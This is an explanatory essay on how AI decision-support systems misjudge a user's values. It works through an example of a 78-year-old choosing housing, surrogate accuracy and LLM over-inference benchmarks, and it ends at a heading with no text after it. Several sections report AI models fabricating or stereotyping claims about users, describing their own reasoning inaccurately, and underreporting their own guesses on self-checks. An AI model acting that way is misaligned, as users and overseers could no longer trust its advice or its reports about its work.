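# Where wrong inferences about a user's values enter AI decision support

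## The pipeline and the model of the user inside it

A decision-support system is a computer program that helps a person choose between options. It collects information about the options, estimates how well each would serve the person's aims, and presents the result as a score, a ranking or advice. Hospitals offer these programs to patients choosing a treatment, and financial firms use them to match investors with portfolios. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, have extended this kind of help to everyday questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, roughly 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, mostly about health, work, relationships or money.

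Advice of this kind depends on facts about the options and on a picture of what the person values. If that picture is wrong, the advice can be poor even when the facts are correct. A nursing home may be as safe as its inspection record suggests and still be the wrong place for a man who cares most about running his own day. The picture of his values can go wrong at several points between the request and the advice, and the right fix depends on where the error occurred.

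The decision-support pipeline is the sequence of stages by which a system turns a request for help into a recommendation. The pipeline includes a preference model, the system's representation of what a person values and how strongly. It may be explicit, as a list of numbers that anyone can inspect, or implicit in how the system behaves. The governing person is the person or group whose values should settle the decision, who may not be the one typing the request.

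### What each stage does

Suppose that Tomas, who is 78, asks a system where he should live. A full pipeline would take his request through the following stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Use of the preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whose values count | The request, and what the system has on the people involved | A governing person | Settles whose values the model should describe |
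| Forming first assumptions | Age, past conversations, data on similar people | A prior: the system's assumptions before any answer | Writes the first version |
| Choosing a question | The current preference model | A topic to ask about | Reads it for what is still uncertain |
| Wording the question and interpreting the answer | The topic, then Tomas's reply | A revised preference model | Rewrites it |
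| Generating options | The request and the preference model | A candidate set: the options that the system can rank at all | Reads it to narrow the search |
| Ranking | The candidate set, with facts about each option | An ordered list | Reads it to trade one advantage against another |
| Presenting and explaining | The ordered list | A recommendation with reasons, and often a default that stands if Tomas does nothing | Reads it to choose what to stress |
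| Learning from the response | Tomas's choice, correction or silence | A preference model for the next round | Rewrites it |

A stage that only reads the preference model can work perfectly and still pass on bad advice. A good ranking stage, for example, will accurately apply any wrong assumptions about Tomas in that model.

Few systems keep the stages this distinct, and most people use systems that look quite different. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents one that comes close, an investment adviser built around an explicit set of weights. The adviser derives a prior from a national survey of investors, chooses each question by how much the answer should narrow the possible rankings, updates the weights after every answer, and recommends a portfolio once the ranking has settled. Developers can inspect the preference model between any two steps.

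### A classical tool and a chat assistant

Annalisa is a classical decision aid. In *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support*, Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues (2016) tried it on Australian men aged 40 to 69 who were considering the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The user sets a slider for each consideration, such as avoiding a needless biopsy, to show how much it matters to him. The program supplies a rating for each option on each consideration, which is an estimated probability adjusted for the user's age and family history. It multiplies each rating by the weight the user gave that consideration, adds up the products for each option and shows each total as a bar.

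Most of the pipeline had run before the man sat down. Developers had chosen the two options (test or no test), gathered the evidence and assumed that the man at the screen was the person whose values should govern the decision. He only had to set the sliders, which were the preference model. *The development and utility of a multicriteria patient decision aid*, on an Annalisa tool for osteoarthritis, reports the advantage that users can change a weight and see the recommendation change.

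Weights that users can see may still misrepresent their values. Salkeld and colleagues randomly assigned 727 men to a version of a decision aid with five fixed considerations and 720 to a version in which they could choose from ten. The aid favoured the test for 4.7% of the men with the fixed list and 61.5% of those with the longer one. Because the men were assigned at random, a difference in their values can hardly explain the gap. The extra considerations, which included the burden on carers and the regret a man expected to feel, changed the result, so at least one version must have misjudged a great many men. The trial had no independent measure of each man's values, so it can't show which version did. Afterwards, 59.5% of the fixed-list group and 68.3% of the longer-list group thought they were likely to seek a test, which fits the longer list's results far better. But around 60% of both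 groups had already said so before they used the aid, and they may have stuck to their plans.

In a chat assistant, one model does nearly all of these jobs. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 mini that draws on the user's past conversations, asks clarifying questions, searches the web, takes feedback such as "Not interested" or "More like this", and writes a buyer's guide. One sample request is for a gift for a four-year-old niece who loves art, so the model must also decide whose taste should count. OpenAI measured accuracy by the share of suggested products that met the user's requirements, such as price or colour. A guide could get a perfect score on that measure and still weigh those products against each other in a way the buyer would reject.

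The preference model in such an assistant is spread over the conversation, the stored memory and the trained network, not set out in a row of sliders, so researchers have to reconstruct it from behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did so by randomly varying the attributes of candidate profiles and regressing the scores from Google's Gemini 2.0 on those attributes. A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation, though nobody had written those weights down. Models have such weights even when they have no information about the user. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for example, estimated the tradeoffs behind LLMs' travel choices and found that the models generally valued a view less than human participants did.

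*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute a model named as the reason for its choice with the attribute indicated by its pattern of choices, and found that the model's own account only partly revealed the structure behind its decisions. Some mismatches came from close calls between several attributes, but others remained even when one attribute was clearly in the lead. An assistant's statement that it put Tomas's independence first is therefore weak evidence that it did.

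Between the sliders and the all-in-one assistant lie many mixed designs. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on LLMs in human decision-making and distinguished 17 roles. A "user aligner" fits its output to the user's preferences, a "formalizer" turns a problem into variables and constraints, and a "criteria applicator" applies a set list of criteria. One system could fill several roles at once. The division of labour matters here because it determines whether the preference model ever appears in a form that someone can check:

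- In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), an LLM reads a statement of the user's priorities and stands in for the user while it goes through the options. One version proposes and refines an explicit formula. The other picks winners from batch after batch and leaves no formula behind.
- Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, has the LLM translate the user's words into numerical settings and leaves the search to a separate solver. In an application to courier deliveries the translation sometimes went wrong, and Ceyhan's response was to argue for showing users the settings so that they can correct them.

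Researchers can separate some of the steps even inside a single LLM. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives a model a list of user preferences, each of which the model should either apply or suppress in the given context. It treats the model's decision about each preference separately from the response the model writes. In this setup, a response can go wrong even when every preference on the list is accurate.

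### The additive value model

Annalisa's arithmetic has a general form, the additive value model, in which the value of an option is the sum of weight times score:

V(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

Here sᵢ(x) is the score of option x on attribute i, from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much a full swing from worst to best on that attribute matters relative to the others, and the weights add up to 1. How a system should set and test the weights is part of the ranking stage.

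Tomas is choosing among three options, each scored on four attributes. All the numbers are invented for illustration. A higher cost score means a cheaper option.

| | Independence | Safety | Closeness to family | Cost | Value by true weights | Value by inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas's true weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Weights the system infers | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | | |
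| A: nursing home | 20 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 51 | 77 |
| B: assisted-living flat | 65 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 | 64.75 |
| C: own home with visiting carers | 95 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 74.5 | 57.75 |

By Tomas's true weights, the nursing home scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 51, and staying at home scores 74.5. The system's inferred weights reverse the order, so it recommends A, the nursing home. Most of the reversal comes from independence, where home scores 75 points higher, and safety, where the nursing home scores 50 points higher. With Tomas's weights, these differences add 37.5 points for home and 10 for the nursing home. With the inferred weights, they add 11.25 for home and 25 for the nursing home.

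The dilemma is common. A survey of Canadians aged 65 and over, cited in *Exploring mobility patterns and social health of older Canadians living at home*, found that the difficult decision they reported most often was whether to stay at home or move into residential care. *Middle aged and older adult's perspectives of their own home environment*, a synthesis of 46 papers on how people see their homes and their future housing, includes independence and finances among its main findings. Four attributes still drastically simplify the decision. In *Choosing between staying at home or moving*, Roy, Dubé and colleagues (2018) reviewed 86 studies and counted 71 factors that seem to influence the choice, including attachment to a familiar place. They also note that most older people would rather stay at home, but that does not establish what a particular man of 78 would want.

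The additive form applies only if the attributes are preferentially independent, as *Priority setting of health interventions* points out. For Tomas, this means that how much closeness to family he would give up for more independence must not depend on how safe or cheap the home is. That condition could easily fail. He may want his family nearby mainly when a home is unsafe, because someone could then look in on him. No four weights would then describe his preferences, and further questions would only lead the system to the least bad set. This problem is called misspecification, which means that no setting of the system's model can match how the person values or chooses.

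Designers accept the risk because sums are easy to compute and explain. Braziunas (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, calls additive models the most widely used in practice but works with a more flexible form. When outcomes are uncertain, the requirement is even stronger. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) describes it as "rather strict" but acknowledges that the additive form has enormous computational advantages. In the running example, Tomas's values are additive, so any error there comes from the weights.

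### Regret

Regret is the value, by the governing person's true preferences, that the person loses by taking the chosen option instead of the best available one. If x* is the best option and x the chosen one, regret is V(x*) − V(x), where V is calculated with the true weights. For Tomas it is 74.5 − 51 = 23.5 points, the largest loss possible among these three options. If he had taken the assisted-living flat, his regret would have been 12 points. The calculation does not use the 77 points that the system assigns to the nursing home. Regret in this sense is not a feeling, and Tomas may settle in contentedly and never find out what he gave up.

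Computing regret requires a person's true weights, which nobody has for real people. Tiwari and colleagues therefore simulated investors. They gave each one hidden weights, had an LLM play the investor in conversation, and scored the recommendations against those weights. Average regret under their system fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five, on their scale of value, while two earlier systems started at 0.678 and 0.651. The hidden values were linear, as was the preference model used to recover them, so the simulation did not test how the system would perform for people whose values a weighted sum cannot describe.

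A system that doesn't know a person's true weights can still limit how bad its recommendation could be. *Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing the option whose largest possible regret, over all the weights the system still considers possible, is smallest. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) explains that when this worst-case regret is zero, the option is guaranteed to be the person's favourite. Suppose the system has correctly set closeness to family at 0.2 and cost at 0.1, but knows only that the weight on independence is between 0.15 and 0.5, with the remainder going to safety. The worst-case regret is then 23.5 for the nursing home, 20.25 for staying at home and 12 for the flat. The rule selects the flat, which is not the best option at either end of the range, but its regret never exceeds 12. This limit is guaranteed only if the true weights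 lie inside the range. A system that had wrongly ruled out any weight on independence above 0.2 would compute a small worst-case regret for the nursing home and recommend it with a guarantee that might not hold.

### Entry points and carried errors

Tomas's regret of 23.5 measures how much he lost but doesn't identify which stage to repair. An entry point is a stage that adds a wrong assumption about the person's values. A carried error is a wrong assumption that an earlier stage made and a later stage applies correctly. An analyst can tell them apart by giving the stage the correct preference model. If its output is then right, the error was carried.

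Testing the ranking stage with the correct weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 gives sums of 51, 62.5 and 74.5, and home ranks first. The ranking stage was therefore sound, and the fault lies in an earlier stage. If an LLM did the ranking instead, received the same weights in its instructions, and still put the nursing home first because it treated safety as overriding for anyone aged 78, the ranking stage would be an entry point, whatever the earlier stages did.

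The test applies slightly differently to stages that rewrite the preference model. Suppose the system starts with Tomas's true weights, and he remarks that he doesn't want to be a worry to anyone. If the system takes this as a plea for safety and changes the weight on safety to 0.5, it has made a correct model wrong, so the interpretation of answers is an entry point.

Without this distinction, a developer who sees only the final advice could adjust the ranking stage to favour home care. That would fix the advice for Tomas but make it wrong for the next user who really does put half the weight on safety.

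Checking only which option wins can also miss a fault. If a ranking stage receives the correct weights but always shifts 0.1 from independence to safety, the scores become 58.5, 63.5 and 69.5. Home still wins, so a check on the winner alone would miss the error, even though the shift has halved home's lead over the flat from 12 points to 6. A ranking stage's output is therefore correct only if its scores are correct. Several stages can also be at fault in the same case, and dividing the loss between them takes more than one such substitution.

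In Annalisa the test takes a few seconds, because the tester only has to move the sliders and read the bars. An all-in-one assistant has no separate place to enter the correct preference model. A tester can write Tomas's weights into the conversation, but stored memories and the model's own habits of weighing can still affect the answer. If the answer is wrong, the assistant may have ranked the options incorrectly, or it may not have applied the weights at all.

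## Deciding whose values count

Suppose Tomas's daughter asks the system where her 78-year-old father should live. When the system asks what matters most, she honestly gives her own priority, which is safety, because she worries that he will fall. The system infers the same weights as before, with half the total on safety, and these match her values exactly. The nursing home is the best choice by her values, but Tomas is the one who will live there, and he still loses 23.5 points.

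Asking the daughter more questions makes the error harder to correct. Suppose the system starts with two candidate profiles, the father's true weights and the daughter's, and gives each a probability of 50%. Averaged over both, his own home scores 66.1 and the nursing home 64, so the system would recommend home. It then asks her a series of questions to which someone with her weights would give the safety-first answer 80% of the time, and someone with his weights 20% of the time. If she gives that answer every time, the probability of her profile rises to 80% after one question, 98.5% after three and 99.9% after five. The first answer is enough to change the recommendation to the nursing home, and the rest only make the system more confident in her profile. Better-chosen questions would raise that confidence faster.

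A minimax-regret rule does not protect against this error, because the range of possible weights narrows around the typist's and excludes Tomas's. Asking the typist to review the result won't help either, since she would approve it. All of these checks compare the profile with the typist's values, so the error only becomes visible when someone compares the profile with Tomas's values.

### Mixed, averaged and borrowed values

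A shared account can produce a profile that fits nobody. Suppose Tomas and his daughter share a tablet, and the assistant attributes everything in its memory to one user. If each has supplied half of the conversation and the inferred weights blend in proportion, the profile puts 0.325 on independence, 0.35 on safety, 0.225 on family and 0.1 on cost. Home still scores slightly higher than the nursing home. Once the daughter has supplied more than about 55% of the conversation, the nursing home scores higher, so the advice about where Tomas should live depends on how much each of them has used the assistant.

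Some systems blend people on purpose. Group recommender systems suggest a film, a restaurant or a trip to several people at once, usually by collecting each member's preferences and combining them. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, describe an early example from 1998, MusicFX, which picked radio stations for a gym according to the tastes of the people exercising there. Even then, one concern was that minority tastes would starve. In Tomas's family the result depends on who is in the group and on how the system combines them:

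| | Value to Tomas | Value to his daughter | Average of the two | Average with a son who shares her weights | Largest loss to father or daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nursing home | 51 | 77 | 64 | 68.3 | 23.5 |
| B: assisted-living flat | 62.5 | 64.75 | 63.6 | 64 | 12.25 |
| C: own home with visiting carers | 74.5 | 57.75 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 19.25 |

Averaging the scores of Tomas and his daughter puts home first. If a son who agrees with his sister is added, the nursing home comes first, and Tomas is outvoted on a decision about his own life. A rule that limits the largest loss would choose the flat, which is the second choice of both father and daughter but comes last in their average. The arithmetic also depends on a point meaning as much to the daughter as to her father, which no questionnaire can establish.

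An average can also hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness. Both groups averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. The men's ratings were all at or just below the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A profile that stored only the average would be identical for both groups.

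The organisation behind a system can also build in its own aims as if they were the user's. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, makes this case about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. It ranked them by disease-free survival, so every patient's list reflected the aim of living as long as possible, even if the patient would have put comfort first. McDougall calls for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by each patient's own goals. Doctor and patient can still bring in the patient's values once they have the list, but she argues that a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller part in the decision. Her argument concerns the design, and she doesn't measure how many patients received treatment that they would have ranked lower.

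A payer's interest in saving money can enter in the same way. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. One worry was that hospitals might use software predictions of patients' wishes to deny expensive care. This is a fear, not a documented case, but such an error would be easy to miss. Suppose a local authority that pays for care tells the system to favour cheaper options, and the system records this as Tomas's own wish to save money. His home is the cheapest of the three options, so the advice would still be right. The error would be noticeable only with a user who is better off somewhere expensive.

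When nobody specifies a value, a language model uses its own defaults, which resemble some people's values more than others'. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models survey questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated respondents and those from more Western countries. The average match ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models, where 1 means identical answers.

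Occhipinti and colleagues found a similar bias when 23 open-weight models rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness without being told whose view to take. Every model's ratings were closer to those of college-educated raters than to those of raters with a high-school education, and most matched White raters better than Black raters. The models matched men and women about equally well. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than opinion in Myanmar and Egypt.

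Asking a second assistant is a weak check on this. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), models that had no information about the user gave similar default answers, with correlations between models of 0.59 to 0.93. Earlier research summarised in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that models also show less variety than people do, so someone with unusual values is especially likely to get a poor match. None of these studies measured how much weight a model gives to a 78-year-old's independence, but they make it unsafe to treat a model's default as neutral. Telling the model Tomas's age and background may not fix this, because it can then infer his values from a stereotype.

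### How well relatives know what someone wants

The system could ask the daughter what her father would want instead of what she wants. That is a better question, but her answer is a prediction. Medical researchers have tested such predictions for decades because relatives often have to decide for patients who no longer can. The usual standard is *substituted judgment*, under which the relative, or surrogate, should choose as the patient would have chosen.

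*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 studies of 2,595 patient–surrogate pairs. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would want to be resuscitated after a stroke had left them in a coma, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment made no difference to accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but 58% for scenarios involving dementia.

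Raw agreement can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about hypothetical strokes. In one scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates correctly predicted 96% of their answers. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting that the patient wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

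Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates with a rule of this kind. The rule, based on polls of the American public, predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are above the 68% in the 2006 review, probably because these scenarios were easier than most in that review. Even so, surrogates who had known the patient for years had no measurable advantage over a rule that used no information about the individual.

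The evidence on conversation is more mixed than the pooled result suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, reports agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to markedly better predictions. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher did better than those who hadn't. Hearing someone explain what matters to them may help more than having once talked about treatment, but two small studies aren't enough to establish this.

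Some surrogates also answer with what would be good for the patient rather than what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Tomas's daughter may well do the same when asked what her father would want.

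Nearly all of this research concerns hypothetical medical treatment, most of it life-saving. A daughter may know much more about how her father likes to spend his mornings than about whether he would accept a ventilator, so the 68% figure isn't an estimate of her accuracy about housing. The figure is still a good reason for the system to treat her account as uncertain evidence about Tomas and to keep it separate from anything he has said himself.

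### Predicting preferences from data

If relatives do no better than a crude rule, a more refined rule might do better than they do. This is the idea behind the patient preference predictor, which *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces to 2007, with a formal proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen, based on the answers of similar people.

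In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built a first version using machine learning, with data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. One model used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and a third added more about individual preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest better than the person's partner did. The best model was 70.6% accurate on this one yes-or-no question, so it was wrong for about three people in ten.

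Critics objected to the method even if it proved accurate, because they thought respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding on the patient's own reasons and values, not on a correlation with people of the same age and religion. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to fine-tune an LLM (train it further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaires or the results of choice experiments. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how the patient would want others to reach the decision, and how strong and certain those preferences are. They had not built it when they wrote the paper.

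One objection to the personalised version is that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. A son who correctly reports what his mother told him last week respects her wishes even if he doesn't understand them. That seems right when someone has the patient's actual words, as the son does, but a model may not have them. Another objection is that people care how others work out their wishes, and some would hate to have it done from their social media posts. The reply is to make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources, which works for those who can still be asked. For patients who lost capacity without leaving instructions, the proposal lists several options, including consent from a relative, but doesn't choose between them.

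In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if a patient's emails say what she would want, doctors and relatives should read the emails rather than consult a model fine-tuned on them. If the emails don't say, the model answers from patterns in its original training data, in the patient's own style, and nobody can tell from the output which has happened. Fine-tuning also loses whether a remark was serious, whom it was meant for and how old it was. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date and context.

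Other critics had raised the fallback to general training data before Marchegiani did. In a reply to them, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) treat it as a technical matter that depends on how developers fine-tune the model. They also cite a study in which a model with access to interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani objects that the model in that study was given the transcripts when it made its predictions, which is different from being fine-tuned on years of messages.

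Her dilemma leaves out a middle case. A patient may never have mentioned life support but have refused help in dozens of small ways, and a model might find a pattern that no single quotation shows. Whether it can do so reliably enough for medical decisions remains an open empirical question. This is hard to test because an incapacitated patient can't confirm the prediction, so researchers mostly have to rely on hypothetical choices by people who can still answer.

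### When it is unclear who should govern

Tomas can speak for himself, so the system can ask him. If he had advanced dementia, his daughter might rightly decide for him, but that would not make her own values the standard. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. Under substituted judgment, her task would be to apply her father's weight of 0.5 on independence, as best she could reconstruct it. The main alternative is the *best interests* standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing what best promotes the person's overall well-being. His preferences would still count, but a serious risk of falling could justify giving safety more weight than he would have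 given it.

Patients and relatives may disagree about which standard applies. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that surrogates often don't know the patient's preferences. In the interview study, 21 of the 26 surrogates supported preference predictors, and the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests. A major theme, however, was that surrogates should determine how to make the decision. If a surrogate is typing and the system simply follows the user, the surrogate's standard applies without anyone having chosen it.

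Incapacity can also be partial. A man who can no longer compare care contracts may still be clear that he wants to choose when he gets up. The system can follow his stated preference about that and leave the choice of contract to his daughter.

A different difficulty arises when the decision affects other people. If living at home means that Tomas's daughter covers every weekend, her interests matter for their own sake. One way to respect them is to let her decide how many weekends she will give, then use her answer when scoring option C, living at home. If she gives none and the safety score for home drops from 45 to 25, its value by Tomas's weights falls from 74.5 to 70.5, still ahead of the flat. Her refusal lowers the score for home without changing how much her father values independence. This approach works less well if she agrees reluctantly and wears herself out, because someone must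 then decide how much her exhaustion should count against his gain. Adding her whole profile to his could also count her interests twice, since, as Earp and colleagues note, concern for family is usually a large part of what patients themselves want.

Past and present wishes can conflict too. Suppose Tomas wrote at 70 that he never wanted to leave his house, and at 78, with dementia, is happiest among the people at a day centre. He could weigh his life as a whole when he wrote the statement, but the present Tomas will be content or miserable with the result. In the 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues allow that current attitudes may be clues to earlier preferences and may also deserve consideration in their own right. They add that even a patient who recovers can't settle what he would have said before the illness, since it may have changed him.

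Preferences also change without illness. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine revised at least one preference within five rounds of scenarios. A system should therefore date each statement and show any conflict to the person with authority to decide. Averaging Tomas's weight of 0.5 from eight years ago with his 0.2 from today would give 0.35, which is wrong for both times.

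### Establishing roles before preferences

Before any question about safety or cost, the system asks the daughter whether she is deciding for herself, for someone else or jointly. If the decision concerns her father, Tomas, it asks whether he can take part and whether anyone has legal authority to act for him. It then keeps a separate profile for each person and labels every statement with its speaker, subject and date. "I couldn't sleep if he lived alone" goes into the daughter's profile. "He hates being told when to eat" goes into Tomas's profile, marked as her report.

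Separate profiles also keep a family's disagreements visible. Jannach and colleagues argue that a group system should show members one another's preferences and support their discussion, instead of judging which options deserve attention. Their paper is an essay and doesn't test this design. They also warn that people adapt their choices to the group. Tomas might do this when his daughter is holding the tablet, so he should answer the main questions on his own where possible.

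The system should confirm Tomas's values with him rather than rely on a file about him. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. The system could tell Tomas that it has safety as the top priority and ask whether that is his view or his daughter's. It can also confirm whether he wants her to decide for him, which he is entitled to choose.

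Developers can test this stage by submitting the same case twice, once with Tomas typing and once with his daughter typing, without changing the facts or the statements about what each of them values. Both times, the system should use the same person's values and rank the options the same way. If it doesn't, it is treating the typist's values as the ones that count.

All of this would take time, mostly from people who are asking for themselves and have no role to clarify. If one request in twenty came from someone in the daughter's position, and a single question prevented the whole loss, asking everyone would save about 1.2 points per request on average. That is easily worth one question when someone is choosing a home, but probably not when they are choosing a film, so a system could ask only when the stakes are high or the request mentions another person.

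Separate profiles raise a privacy problem, because the system would hold sensitive information about Tomas that he may not have agreed to share. Establishing who has the authority to decide for him is even harder. A chat assistant can ask whether the daughter has power of attorney, but it can't verify her answer from the conversation, and a relative who wants control can lie. Contacting Tomas may also delay an urgent move or start a family argument.

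If he can't be reached, the system can still help without presenting a guess about his values as fact. It could show his daughter that the nursing home ranks first by her priorities, and that his own home would rank first if independence matters to him as much as she suspects. It could label the second result as based on her account of his values.

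## Forming first assumptions about the user

Once the system has established that Tomas's own values should decide where he lives, it still needs a prior, an initial estimate of those values. Equal weights would not be a neutral prior. With 0.25 on each attribute, his own home scores 65, the nursing home 61.25 and the flat 60, so the system would recommend home. That happens to be right for Tomas, but a man who really had the safety-first weights that the system inferred for Tomas would lose 19.25 points by taking the same advice.

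Most systems start with some information about the user. A chat assistant may have a profile, notes from past conversations and cues such as the user's age or job, usually as text before the request. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, the facts a system extracts from users' messages, from inference, the conclusions it draws that users never stated.

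Suppose Tomas asked in March about grab rails for a bath. The assistant can remember that he asked, but "worries about falling" is an inference, and it could be wrong because he may have been asking for a neighbour. From that inference, the assistant could easily go on to assume that he gives safety a lot of weight. Once the guess is stored as a sentence, it looks the same as a fact such as "is 78", with no sign of how uncertain it is.

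### Claims that go beyond the evidence

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models make such guesses. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 fictional users with 15 attributes each, but the models see only three facts about each user. One user, for example, is a software engineer who went climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over the morning coffee. Twelve models each carried out six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift. A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and sorted them into four classes. The invented examples below are about Tomas, who has said only that he is 78, used to be a joiner and walks to his allotment every morning.

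| Class | What the claim does | Example for Tomas | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | He goes to his allotment every day | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | He enjoys gardening | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Applies a belief about a group | At his age, he puts safety first | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | He wants to live near his grandchildren | 31.1% |

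Sun and colleagues count the stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference, which made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims. To check the judge, a person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27.0% for the birthday gift, since a model could pick something for climbing, and 57.8% for describing the user's home, which the facts usually didn't cover. It was 48.2% for letters of recommendation, largely because the models made up the achievements such letters need. The task closest to inferring values, naming what stresses the user most, had a rate of 39.8%. No task required a model to weigh up a decision, so the study doesn't show how often an assistant would invent the weight a user puts on safety.

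The figures measure how much the models guessed, not how often they were wrong. The judge assigned the four classes from the three facts alone, so a correct guess about someone's home still counted as over-inference. Some tasks also made unsupported claims hard to avoid. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, even the claim that the user was planning a trip counted as unsupported. For decision support, guessing is a problem even when many of the guesses are right, because the user can't tell from a fluent response which ones are.

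Models over-inferred in 37.0% of claims about users who defied a stereotype, compared with 44.8% for users who fitted one. For one user who defied a stereotype, the three facts the models were given included that he was a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. The lower rate may not apply to someone who has unusual values but hasn't mentioned them yet.

### Asking the model to check itself

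MirageBench shows that models' own reports of how much they guessed are a poor basis for choosing between them. After each task, the models sorted their own claims into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference, 13.0%, but had the most according to the judge, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 reported the most, 58.2%, while the judge put it at 43.1%, near the middle. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06. With so few models, the evidence can't establish that the models reporting least are the worst. The two measures probably differ because some models label their own guesses more strictly than others.

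Self-reports are more useful for comparing responses from a single model. Sun and colleagues tested how well each model's self-reports identified the responses in which the model had over-inferred more than usual. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the twelve models scored from 0.58 to 0.83, with nine above 0.75. A developer could use a model's self-reports to decide which of its responses to inspect first.

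The form of the request also matters. When a model's only task was to list what it could infer from the three facts and explain its reasoning, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. That may not be quite the same measure as over-inference, but the gap is large enough to suggest having the assistant list its assumptions about Tomas before it writes any advice. He could also correct the list.

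### When guesses build up in memory

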